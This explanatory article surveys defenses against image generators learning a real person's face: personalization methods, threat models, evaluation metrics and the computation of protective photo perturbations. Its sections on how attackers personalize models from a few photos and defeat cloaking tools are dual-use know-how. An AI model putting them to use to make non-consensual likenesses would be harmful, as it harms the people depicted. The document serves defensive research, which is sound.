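# Preventing generative models from learning a real person's likeness

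## How an image generator learns a face from a few photos

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Since 2022, users have also been able to adapt a generator to depict a particular person or object, usually with three to five ordinary photos. Researchers call this personalization. A user can put a relative into a birthday card this way, or a stranger into a scene she was never in. Many generators have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run or change them on a private machine. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, link personalization to non-consensual imagery and impersonation fraud against ordinary individuals. Technical countermeasures interfere with some part of how a generator learns a face. They include slightly altering photos before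 publication, removing a person from a trained model, and changing a model's weights before release.

### Latent diffusion

Most of this research uses latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Stable Diffusion is the best-known family. In these models, an encoder compresses pictures, a denoiser generates new ones in compressed form, and a decoder turns the compressed form back into pictures.

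The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into an image, so that $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x)) \approx x$. Most of the bits in a digital photo record detail too fine for a viewer to notice. The encoder drops much of that detail, so the denoiser can work on the latent with much less computation than the full image would need.

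To train the denoiser, developers take the latent of a training image and mix random noise into it:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $t$ is a timestep between 1 and some maximum $T$. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows. At a small $t$ the picture is nearly intact, and close to $T$ almost nothing but noise remains. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ is a neural network with weights $\theta$. It receives the noisy latent, the timestep and the image's caption, and it outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

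$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The caption is $y$, and $\tau(y)$ is the list of vectors a text encoder makes from it. The double bars with the exponent give the sum of squared differences between the true noise and the estimate. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images with their captions, noise samples and timesteps. The caption reaches the denoiser through cross-attention. In several layers, the denoiser computes how relevant each word is to each location in the image and gives that location a mixture of the word vectors, weighted by relevance.

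Generation starts from pure noise. The denoiser removes a little of it at a time, guided by the prompt, and the decoder turns the resulting latent into a picture.

Some newer generators use a slightly different loss. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a Black Forest Labs model trained by flow matching. The noisy latent is a straight-line blend, $z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the difference $\epsilon - z$ instead of the noise alone. Training still adds noise to a known picture, compares the network's output with the known answer, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. Neither loss has a term for whose face is in the picture or whether that person agreed, so any photo that enters as $z$ pulls the weights toward reconstructing it.

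### Personalization as further training

Personalization by fine-tuning runs the same loss again on a handful of new pictures. Park, Kang and Ahn write the effect of one photo in a form that makes the variants easy to compare. Call the denoiser's estimate minus the true noise the residual, $r$. The gradient, which tells training how to change the parameters, is then

$$\nabla_\theta L = 2\, J_\theta^{\top} r$$

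where $J_\theta$, the Jacobian, records how much each number in the output moves when each trainable parameter moves. At the outset the residual depends only on the photo (with its prompt and noise) and on the weights the user downloaded. The Jacobian depends in addition on which parameters the user has opened to training. Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA differ largely in that choice.

Textual Inversion trains the fewest parameters. A text encoder first replaces each word of a prompt with a vector from a fixed table. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) adds one made-up word to the table and searches for the vector that minimizes the loss on three to five pictures of a subject, leaving the denoiser and the text encoder unchanged. The new word can then be used in a sentence like any other. The method is useful because words convey likeness poorly. When Gal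 and colleagues asked annotators to describe objects so that an artist could redraw them, the generator missed the finer features even with descriptions of up to 30 words. A single learned vector did better, though it still tended to capture a subject's general character more than its precise shape. Gal and colleagues wrote at the time that their model did not preserve identity well enough for forged pictures of private people to be a concern.

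That reassurance was about one method, and a stronger method, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), came out the same month. It trains all layers of the denoiser itself. The user pairs each photo with a prompt made of a rare word and a class noun, such as "person". The word must be rare because training would first have to undo a common word's existing meaning. The class noun connects the new subject to what the model has already learned about subjects of that kind.

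Retraining the whole network on a few pictures has two side effects. The class noun drifts, so that "dog" comes to mean this dog, and the outputs lose variety and repeat the poses in the photos. DreamBooth counters both with a second term in the loss, the prior-preservation term. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, state the objective for latents in essentially this form:

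$$L_{DB}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c_{pr})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the subject's photos under the prompt $c$, which contains the rare word. In the right-hand term, $z'$ comes from pictures that the original model generated for the plain class prompt $c_{pr}$, such as "a photo of a person". The primes mark separate samples of noise and timestep, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the right-hand term. This term limits how much the model's general representation of people changes as it learns the new face. Ruiz and colleagues found that it made the outputs more varied but slightly less faithful to the subject.

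For the DreamBooth paper, 72 people compared DreamBooth with Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion. They judged that DreamBooth produced the better likeness in 68% of comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22%, and could not decide in the rest. The 30 subjects were objects and pets, so evidence about human faces has to come from later work.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, answers a different question: how to fine-tune without storing a whole new model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. A layer's weights form a large matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W_0$ fixed and trains an add-on,

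$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ (a whole number here, unrelated to the residual) is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Two thin matrices hold far fewer numbers than one big one. On GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, the file for one adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The owner can add the product $BA$ into the original weights, subtract it again, or swap in another. Hu and colleagues' explanation for why so little suffices is that adapting a well-trained model to a new task requires a change of low intrinsic rank, because most of what the task needs is already there.

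Users can combine DreamBooth and LoRA because DreamBooth sets the prompts and the loss used in training, while LoRA determines which weights training can change. Park, Kang and Ahn describe a LoRA add-on as the usual way to personalize a generator. The person's likeness is then stored in a small file, separate from the generator.

### Generators that take the face as an input

Reference-image generators need no training on the person. Their developers have already trained them on many other people to copy an identity from a supplied photo.

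One way to supply it is as a face embedding, the list of numbers that a face recognition network uses to tell people apart. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *InstantID*, freeze an existing generator and train add-on modules on about 60 million images, mostly of people. One module gives the denoiser a second cross-attention beside the one for text. The two results add up:

$$Z_{new} = \text{Attention}(Q, K^t, V^t) + \lambda\,\text{Attention}(Q, K^i, V^i)$$

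$Q$ is computed from the image being generated, $K^t$ and $V^t$ from the prompt, and $K^i$ and $V^i$ from the reference face, while $\lambda$ sets how strongly the face influences the result. Another module takes the face embedding and the rough positions of the eyes, nose and mouth corners. Earlier adapters used CLIP, a general image encoder whose features mostly describe composition, style and colour, whereas a face recognizer's features are specific to the individual. The paper rates its results, from one photo and with no further training, as able to match or beat those of LoRA add-ons made from several photos.

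The other way is to give the model the photo itself as input. FLUX.1 Kontext's encoder turns the reference picture into a sequence of latent tokens, and the model places these next to the tokens of the picture it is generating, so every part of the new image can draw on every part of the reference. An offset in the position codes distinguishes the two sets of tokens. The model generates a picture in three to five seconds. Batifol and colleagues trained it on millions of related image pairs, and they compare the result to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

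In February 2026, *Inject Where It Matters* said that tuning-free methods had gradually become mainstream. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) examines what such models store about a person and finds a set of latent tokens with distinct roles, some of them tied to particular regions of the face. Tuning-free methods make a large practical difference for defenders because the user only gives the generator a picture, so a measure designed to disrupt training has no training to disrupt.

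### Known people and unseen people

An image generator can produce some celebrities' faces from their names alone, without fine-tuning or a reference photo, because their pictures appear so often in its training data. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures this requires. They counted the pictures of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians in the public datasets behind Stable Diffusion, generated 1,000 images per name, and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones. The similarity was near zero for people with few training pictures. It jumped at about 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and at about 527 and 369 in version 2.1. Fifteen human raters largely agreed with the automatic scores.

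These are averages over a group, and an individual's raw count can be misleading. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that spelling but came out recognizable, because another 12,177 carried the name Thandie. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures, but she was alone in only six of them and came out poorly. Most private people have far fewer than hundreds of captioned pictures in any dataset, so typing one of their names into the generator produces a picture of somebody else.

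Yet three to five photos are enough to personalize a model. Verma and colleagues note that their threshold applies to ordinary pretraining, not fine-tuning. Part of the gap must arise because pretraining scatters a few hundred pictures of a person among more than two billion others, while fine-tuning spends every step on one subject. The larger part probably comes from what the model has already learned about faces in general, such as how a head looks in profile and how light falls on skin. The new photos only have to single out one face among those it could already draw.

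Ruiz and colleagues showed this effect for objects and pets by varying the class noun. They personalized a generator on five subjects and scored the likeness with DINO, an image-comparison network. The score was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one, and 0.303 with none. A backpack introduced as a "can" sometimes came out cylindrical. The photos were the same each time, but the noun changed the model's access to what it had learned about the class.

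*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) offers the closest evidence for faces. The study fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion model on some 65,000 synthetic identities, training a separate LoRA add-on of about 100,000 numbers for each, and found that the add-ons lie close to a common subspace with far fewer dimensions. A random point in that subspace gives a new face that stays consistent from picture to picture. For each of 100 real people, the study then searched only within the subspace for the add-on that best fitted a single photo. The generated faces scored 0.64 for similarity to the person, against 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning on one photo, which tends to memorize the photo without preserving the person's likeness. Ordinary fine-tuning on several images per person, themselves synthesized, reached 0.69. Knowledge of how other faces vary therefore closed most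 of the gap between using one photo and using several. However, people with features that were rare among the 65,000 identities came out as the nearest face in the subspace.

### Where a defender can act

The gradient formula above depends on a photo, the model's existing weights and a rule for how those weights respond, and a defender can interfere with any of them.

The person pictured controls one part of this process, the photos. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) proposes that she publish a slightly altered copy of each photo and keep the original private, so that a stranger who collects her photos trains on the altered copies. She doesn't need a developer's cooperation to do this, but she can't take back the unaltered photos that are already online.

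A developer controls what the model already contains, and can try to erase a celebrity so that the name no longer produces the face. For someone who was not in the training data, the model has no link between name and face to remove. It can learn her face easily because of its general knowledge of faces, and without that knowledge it could not generate images of people.

A developer can also try to change how the weights respond to training, so that fine-tuning on a face fails but the released model otherwise works normally. In principle this would protect even people the developer has never heard of. The defense has to work on machines the developer does not control, whichever parameters the user trains. It does not protect against a generator that takes the face as an input, because that kind of generator doesn't change its weights to reproduce a face.

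## Describing the attacker and measuring likeness

Whichever part of the process a defender interferes with, the attacker is someone who has a few photos of a person and wants to generate more without that person's consent. They run an open-weight generator on their own machine, where no company can read the prompts or block the results. They can pick any generator and any personalization method, train as often as they like, and generate hundreds of pictures to keep one. Some attackers are adaptive, meaning they know about the protection and choose their methods to defeat it.

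The attacker can't train a large generator from scratch and doesn't have the originals of photos that the person published only in altered form.

Le and colleagues count a defense as successful if the generated picture is badly distorted, shows no recognizable human, or shows somebody else. The defender therefore has to spoil every generated picture, because the attacker needs only one that is clear enough to use and shows the target's face.

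For defenses that alter photos, Le and colleagues distinguish three kinds of setting. In the convenient setting, the defender knows which generator the attacker will start from, which rare word will stand for the person, and which prompt the attacker will train with. In an adverse setting, the defender has to guess at least one of these. In the uncontrolled setting, the attacker has some unaltered photos to mix with the altered ones.

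Le and colleagues argued in 2023 that the convenient setting was realistic, because Stable Diffusion was the only large open generator and people tend to keep the defaults in DreamBooth's code. But Black Forest Labs released Flux, another large open generator, in August 2024, and by the end of that year Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, had found 1,271 Flux variants made to depict identifiable people. An attacker who can choose any generator belongs in the adverse settings. If the person already has ordinary photos online, as most people do, the attacker also belongs in the uncontrolled setting. All three settings describe what the defender knows or controls, and none requires the attacker to know anything about the defense, so a method can do well in all three without being tested against an adaptive attacker.

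### The attacker moves last

Once a stranger has saved an altered photo, the person in it can no longer change the alteration, but the stranger can still choose how to train on it. Researchers first studied the consequences of this in face recognition, where *Fawkes* (2020) and *LowKey* (2021) introduced tools that alter photos before publication. Both tools use known face recognizers as surrogates to compute small pixel changes, in the hope that these also work on other recognizers. A recognizer built from the altered photos then associates the person with features that her ordinary pictures don't have, so it fails to identify her in, for example, a security camera image. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021.

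Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, objected that the usual test of such tools leaves out time. The user alters her photos, somebody trains a recognizer on them, and the test ends. In reality, the company that builds the recognizer keeps its old photos and continues to collect new ones. If it later finds a training method that resists the alterations made up to some date, it can train on photos from before that date and ignore everything newer. Improving the alterations later doesn't help the user then, because her face changes slowly and the old photos still identify her. They conclude that there can be no arms race, since an alteration has to withstand every method invented while the photo remains useful.

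One study used photos of 530 celebrities to test two ways a company could defeat tools that alter photos to protect users from facial recognition. In one, the company adapts by running other people's photos through the public tools and fine-tuning a recognizer to treat the altered and unaltered versions as the same person. Before this training, the recognizer misidentified protected users 55 to 77% of the time, against 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, it made no more errors on protected users than on anyone else. A separate detector could also tell altered photos from unaltered ones, with precision and recall of 99.8%.

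The company can also wait for a newer recognizer that the alterations don't fool. The original Fawkes raised the error rate substantially only for its surrogate, the recognizer it was computed on. An update in April 2021 reached 100% error on its new surrogate and also worked against several other recognizers, but it failed against MagFace, a newer one. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recognizer that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP. Updating did not restore users' protection either. When half of a person's photos carried the old Fawkes alteration and half the new one, the error rate on the new version's surrogate was 6%.

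The dates in this experiment slightly weaken the claim about waiting, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. So the experiment partly showed that alterations fail on recognizers that differ enough from the surrogates, whether or not those recognizers are newer. This is worse for the user, because the attacker doesn't have to wait.

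The developer of a released model also moves before the attacker. A developer who removes a celebrity from a generator, or hardens its weights, can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The attacker can inspect and alter every weight, which is much more access than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed to defeat Fawkes. The attacker can also use a different generator, so hardening one model helps only to the extent that comparable unhardened models are hard to get.

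### What a defense would need to escape this

The argument has to be adjusted for image generators. A company that recognizes millions of people may never notice that its system fails for one of them, whereas someone personalizing a generator can see from the pictures that the training went wrong and try again. This difference favors the attacker. But a recognizer only has to tell one person from another, while a generator has to reproduce what she looks like, so traces of an alteration that don't affect recognition might still ruin a picture. The error rates for Fawkes and LowKey therefore can't be carried over to generators, and only experiments on generators can show how much protection remains.

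The argument shows that lasting protection from a fixed method is hard to achieve, though not that every fixed method must fail. The most direct approach is to remove the person's identity from the photo, because no later method can recover information that is gone. But people publish photos so that their friends can recognize them, and if a friend can recognize the face, the information is still there for a good enough model to use.

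Replacing the face avoids that problem, but the image no longer shows the person, and the replacement may still be reversible. *HYDRO* (2026) describes an attack that trains a model to restore the original face from its replacement. Against five earlier methods that substitute another face, the attack recovered the identity more than 72% of the time. Against HYDRO's own method, which adds noise and then cleans up the image with a diffusion model, it succeeded in 2 to 10% of cases on average, depending on how strict the recognizer was.

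Another possibility is to make each user's alteration depend on random numbers that only she knows, so that an attacker could not learn to undo it by practicing on other people's photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such an alteration an open problem and point out that it would still be vulnerable to an attacker who waits for better models.

A defender can also wait to see the attack before choosing a defense. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can change its filters after seeing how people get around them, but this requires keeping the model's weights closed. Laws can restrict the attacker's choices even after publication, which is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues end by calling for legislation rather than better alterations.

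A more modest goal is to make the attack slower or harder without claiming to prevent it. Six months of protection could matter a great deal to someone whose former partner is angry now. The order-of-moves argument has little force against such a claim, as long as the claim specifies which attackers it covers and for how long. The danger is that people will take this as a stronger promise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about users who would otherwise have kept their photos offline but publish them because they trust the tool. *LowKey* warns that specially engineered systems may get around it and asks users to stay cautious.

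### How common this attacker is

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found that, by December 2024, Civitai, a website for sharing image models, had 34,439 models that users had tagged "Celebrity". These models had been downloaded about 14.9 million times in total, and users had tagged 80% of them as LoRA add-ons. In a separate sample that the researchers labeled by hand, 96% of the 2,083 models of real people depicted women.

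These figures count models and downloads, not victims or attackers. Several models can depict the same person, and one user can download many models. The count also leaves out untagged models and models that people keep private, so the true number of personalized models is certainly higher.

Some of the people in these models are not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one Civitai user had offered a reward for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 14 months of these paid requests and found that most were for tools that steer a generator. An attacker who can pay for a model doesn't need to know how to make one, so a protection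 that only stops beginners may fail when they hire someone more skilled.

Of the 2,804 users who had shared a "Celebrity" model, 1,397 had shared only one, while one had shared 975. Many model descriptions mentioned as few as 20 training photos, some of the most popular mentioned around 200, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Le et al. and Park et al. both evaluate their protections with four photos per person. A real attacker may have several times as many, which makes it more likely that some are unaltered.

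### Face detection, identity scores and their product

To test a protection, researchers personalize a generator on protected photos, generate a batch of pictures, and score them automatically. The face detection failure rate (FDFR) is the share of pictures in which a face detector finds no face. Identity score matching (ISM) measures how closely the detected faces resemble the real person. Le and colleagues compute ISM by comparing each face's embedding from the ArcFace recognizer with the average embedding of the person's clean photos.

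If the batch has $N$ pictures and the detector finds a face in $M$ of them, then

$$\text{FDFR} = 1 - \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{ISM} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(e_i, \bar{e})$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th detected face and $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding of the clean photos. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. (Le and colleagues call it a cosine distance, but their numbers behave as a similarity, with higher values for better likeness.)

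A high FDFR and a low ISM both mean more protection. ISM says nothing about pictures without a detected face, so neither number is enough without the other. Park and colleagues combine them into one score:

$$\text{FSS} = (1-\text{FDFR})\times\text{ISM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(e_i,\bar{e})$$

FSS is the average similarity over the whole batch, with every faceless picture counted as zero. Lower means more protection.

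On VGGFace2, a dataset of face photos, Le and colleagues generated 30 pictures per person and prompt. Without protection the average FDFR was 0.07 and the ISM was 0.63. With their best protection, and in the convenient setting, the FDFR was 0.63 and the ISM was 0.33. Multiplying these averages gives an FSS of about 0.59 without protection and 0.12 with it, a drop of roughly 80%. (Park and colleagues calculate FSS for each person before averaging, which can give slightly different values.)

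The improvement looks smaller to an attacker, who needs only one good likeness. With an FDFR of 0.63, about 11 of the 30 pictures still contain a face. Their average similarity of 0.33 could mean that all 11 are poor likenesses, or that ten score 0.30 and one scores 0.63, which is as good as a typical picture from an unprotected model.

FSS can hide this even more. Suppose one protection removes the face from 27 of 30 pictures but leaves the other three at a similarity of 0.60, while another leaves a face in every picture at a similarity of 0.06. Both have an FSS of 0.06, but only the first gives the attacker any good likenesses.

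Human judgments suggest that the problem is real. Le and colleagues asked 40 people to look at six pictures from each model and count how many showed the right person. The average was 3.70 for unprotected models and 1.16 for protected ones, or about 19% of the protected pictures. If each new picture had an independent 19% chance of showing the right person, a batch of 20 would contain at least one with a probability of about 99%:

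$$1-(1-0.19)^{20} \approx 0.99$$

Pictures from the same model are not really independent, and the protection may work completely for some people and hardly at all for others. Still, a test that accounts for unlimited attempts should report, along with the average, either the highest likeness score for each person or the share of pictures above a stated threshold.

### What score counts as the same person

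A face recognizer declares a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold. Its operator sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-accept rate, which is how often the recognizer wrongly matches two different people. A bank might tolerate one error in 100,000 comparisons, while the police might accept many more to get a list of candidates.

Published thresholds differ a good deal. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, calibrated four recognizers on the same photos. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, used several recognizers together. *HYDRO* and *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) give thresholds for ArcFace.

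| Source | False-accept rate | Similarity needed for a match | Is 0.33 a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parlayıcı and colleagues, four recognizers | 1 in 100 | 0.18, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.47 | Yes for three, no for one |
| Wei and colleagues, several recognizers combined | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, several recognizers combined | 1 in 10,000 | 0.32 | Yes, barely |
| *HYDRO*, ArcFace | 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 | Yes |
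| *HYDRO*, ArcFace | 1 in 100,000 | 0.38 | No |
| *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, ArcFace | 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | No |

No single ISM value means "the same person". The thresholds in the table run from about 0.2 to 0.5, and Le and colleagues report a score of 0.33 for protected photos, near the middle of that range. At that score, many recognizers would still match the generated face to the real person, even though the score has dropped by almost half. The table is only a rough guide because its thresholds come from comparisons between single photos, while ISM compares a face with the average of several photos, which tends to give higher values.

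The two ArcFace thresholds at 1 in 1,000 are 0.24 and 0.50, so the recognizer's name alone doesn't determine the threshold. It also depends on the calibration photos and on how the software prepares a face. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the threshold for one recognizer was 0.29 when the software first aligned and cropped the face and 0.40 when it shrank the whole photo instead. Evaluators who use a threshold should set it on their own recognizer, with photos of different people prepared in the same way as the generated ones.

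### Signs of a weak evaluation

A reader who has to judge a protection can look for the following problems.

- The evaluation has no unprotected baseline. Park and colleagues measured an ISM of 0.454 without any protection, compared with 0.63 for Le and colleagues. A protected score of 0.33 would be a drop of 27% from one baseline and 48% from the other. Judged by the strictest threshold in the table, the unprotected generator of Park and colleagues would already seem safe.
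- The results come from one identity or a handful. Le and colleagues used 50 people from each of two datasets, and Park and colleagues used 20 in their main comparison. Even then, an average over people can conceal somebody whom the method doesn't protect at all, so the worst result matters too.
- The attacker uses one training script, usually the one the defender had in mind when computing the protection. This tests the convenient setting only.
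- The attacker never responds to the protection. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the attacker may process the photos before training, but the processing doesn't depend on which protection the photos carry. That is a useful test, though not of an adaptive attacker.
- The evaluation treats poor image quality as if it were a loss of identity. In the user study by Le and colleagues, the protection cut the number of good-quality pictures by 91%, from 4.72 to 0.42 out of six, but the number showing the right person fell by only 69%. Some pictures were ugly and still recognizable, and an ugly picture can be enough to humiliate someone.
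- A single recognizer judges the likeness. Wei and colleagues average three because a method can fool one recognizer without fooling others. How the software feeds pictures to a recognizer matters as well: when Parlayıcı and colleagues aligned and cropped faces the way deployed systems do, a standard cloak against face recognition lost 56% of its measured protection, although the image files were identical.
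- The comparison ignores how visible the alterations are. A larger perturbation budget, meaning a larger permitted change to each pixel, usually gives more protection and a worse-looking photo. Ye, Chen and Wang, in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight methods at several budgets for this reason.
- No people judged the pictures. Some of the altered faces that Wei and colleagues examined look unchanged to a human viewer even though the alteration targets recognizers. Friends, employers and classmates will look at a fake picture themselves, and a low ISM doesn't establish that they would fail to recognize her.

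## Computing a protective perturbation for a photo

A defender alters photos before publishing them, and the attacker later trains a model on the altered photos. Each change to the pixels therefore also changes the model that the defender wants to disrupt. Earlier research on fooling image classifiers addressed an easier problem, because the classifier was already trained.

### A problem with two levels

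Le and colleagues write this as two nested problems. Suppose a person has $N$ clean photos $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each. An attacker who runs DreamBooth on the altered photos gets the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{DB}(\theta;\, x_i+\delta_i)$$

and the defender looks for the perturbations that achieve

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta^*;\, x_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

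Here $L$ is the ordinary denoising loss, $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any color value in the photo, and $\eta$ is the limit on that change. The perturbation is meant to make the attacker's model fit the altered photos so closely that it does badly on the originals.

The defender wants to stop anyone from making a usable picture of the person in the photos. No single formula measures that, so Le and colleagues use the model's loss on the clean photos as a proxy. A model that reconstructs the clean photos badly will probably also draw the person badly, but a high loss can come from ugly textures as well as from a wrong face.

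An exact solution is impractical to compute. Training one DreamBooth model took Le and colleagues 15 minutes and 1,000 steps on a data-center graphics card. To determine exactly how one pixel affects the result, a defender would have to trace its influence through all those steps, then repeat this after each small change to the photo. Practical methods use a surrogate in place of the attacker's future model. They differ in how they prepare the surrogate and which of its errors they try to increase.

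### Projected gradient descent

Most of these methods change the pixels with the same procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers had already used against classifiers. Ordinary training keeps the picture constant and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. PGD keeps the weights constant and adjusts the picture, in this case to raise the loss:

1. Start from the clean photo.
2. Encode the photo, add random noise at a random timestep, and compute the surrogate's loss.
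3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every color value in the photo. A positive gradient means that a small increase in that value would raise the loss.
4. Move every value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a value is now more than $\eta$ away from where it started, set it back to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for values outside the valid range of colors.
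6. Repeat from step 2, often a hundred times or more.

As a formula, one round is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\eta}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta;\, x^{k})\right)\right)$$

where $\Pi_\eta$ is the correction in step 5, called the projection. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 6 and the step is 1. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 126 after six rounds and remains there.

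PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the same amount in each round. This suits the budget, which limits the change to each value regardless of how much the others change. The defender needs many rounds because the noise is random. The gradient for one noise sample is a poor guide to the next, and she can't know which samples the attacker's training will draw, so she needs changes that raise the loss for most of them.

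### A fixed surrogate and a retrained one

Le and colleagues tested two ways of preparing the surrogate. Both need a few extra clean photos of the person.

The simpler method is fully-trained surrogate model guidance (FSMG). The defender runs DreamBooth once on the extra photos, freezes the resulting model, and uses PGD to alter each photo she wants to publish so that the model's loss on it rises. She can reuse the surrogate for later photos. However, the surrogate learned her face from clean photos, whereas the attacker's model will learn it from altered ones.

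Alternating surrogate and perturbation learning (ASPL) tries to close that gap. It starts with the generator's original weights as the surrogate and repeats the following round:

- Copy the surrogate and briefly fine-tune the copy on the extra clean photos, so that it begins to learn the person.
- Use PGD to change the photos for publication so that the copy's loss on them rises.
- Discard the copy and fine-tune the surrogate itself on the altered photos, as the attacker would.

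The surrogate therefore goes through a short, rough imitation of the attacker's training while the perturbation is still being computed. *DDAP* (2024), a later study of photo protection, objects that a real attacker trains for about 1,000 steps, while the surrogate trains for only a few.

For the main test, Le and colleagues protected four photos of each of 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 from CelebA-HQ, a dataset of high-quality celebrity portraits. The attacker fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected photos without compressing, blurring or otherwise processing them. In this convenient setting, the surrogate matched the attacker's generator and training prompt. Each cell gives FDFR, ISM and their combination, FSS, calculated here by multiplying the published averages.

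| Dataset and prompt for the generated pictures | No protection | FSMG (fixed) | ASPL (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, same prompt as in training | 0.07 / 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.33 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.33 / 0.12 |
| VGGFace2, new prompt for a portrait | 0.21 / 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.76 / 0.28 / 0.07 |
| CelebA-HQ, same prompt as in training | 0.10 / 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.34 / 0.48 / 0.32 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.35 |
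| CelebA-HQ, new prompt for a portrait | 0.26 / 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.39 / 0.26 |

Retraining the surrogate helped on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA-HQ, where the fixed surrogate did slightly better. Results differed more between datasets than between algorithms. With ASPL, the FSS for a new portrait prompt fell by 82% on VGGFace2 but only 21% on CelebA-HQ. Le and colleagues suggest that the CelebA-HQ photos vary less in pose and quality, which weakens the perturbations' combined effect. If so, a person whose public photos are all well-lit portraits gets less protection than someone with varied snapshots. The 40-person user study used only VGGFace2, where the protection worked better.

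### Which error to increase

The denoising loss is not the only possible target. PhotoGuard, a 2023 method against malicious photo editing, disturbs the encoder instead. As Park and colleagues describe their version of it, PGD brings the latent of the protected photo close to the latent of some other picture $x_{tar}$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_{tar}) \rVert_2^2$$

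The photo still looks like the person to a human viewer, but the denoiser trains on a latent that partly describes a different image. *DDAP* notes that the encoder stays fixed during fine-tuning, so the defender doesn't have to predict how training will change it. But the perturbation is specific to one encoder and may do little against a generator that uses a different one. Mist, also from 2023, adds the denoising loss to the same encoder term.

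AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth both raise only the denoising loss. AdvDM uses the generator's original weights as its surrogate, while Anti-DreamBooth uses a surrogate that has begun to learn the person. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (Wang et al.) adds two networks that predict how much people would like the whole image and the face. PGD then raises the denoising loss while lowering both ratings of the picture the surrogate produces in a single denoising step. On ten people from CelebA-HQ, this reduced average face similarity from 0.498 to 0.117, compared with 0.332 for Anti-DreamBooth's ASPL.

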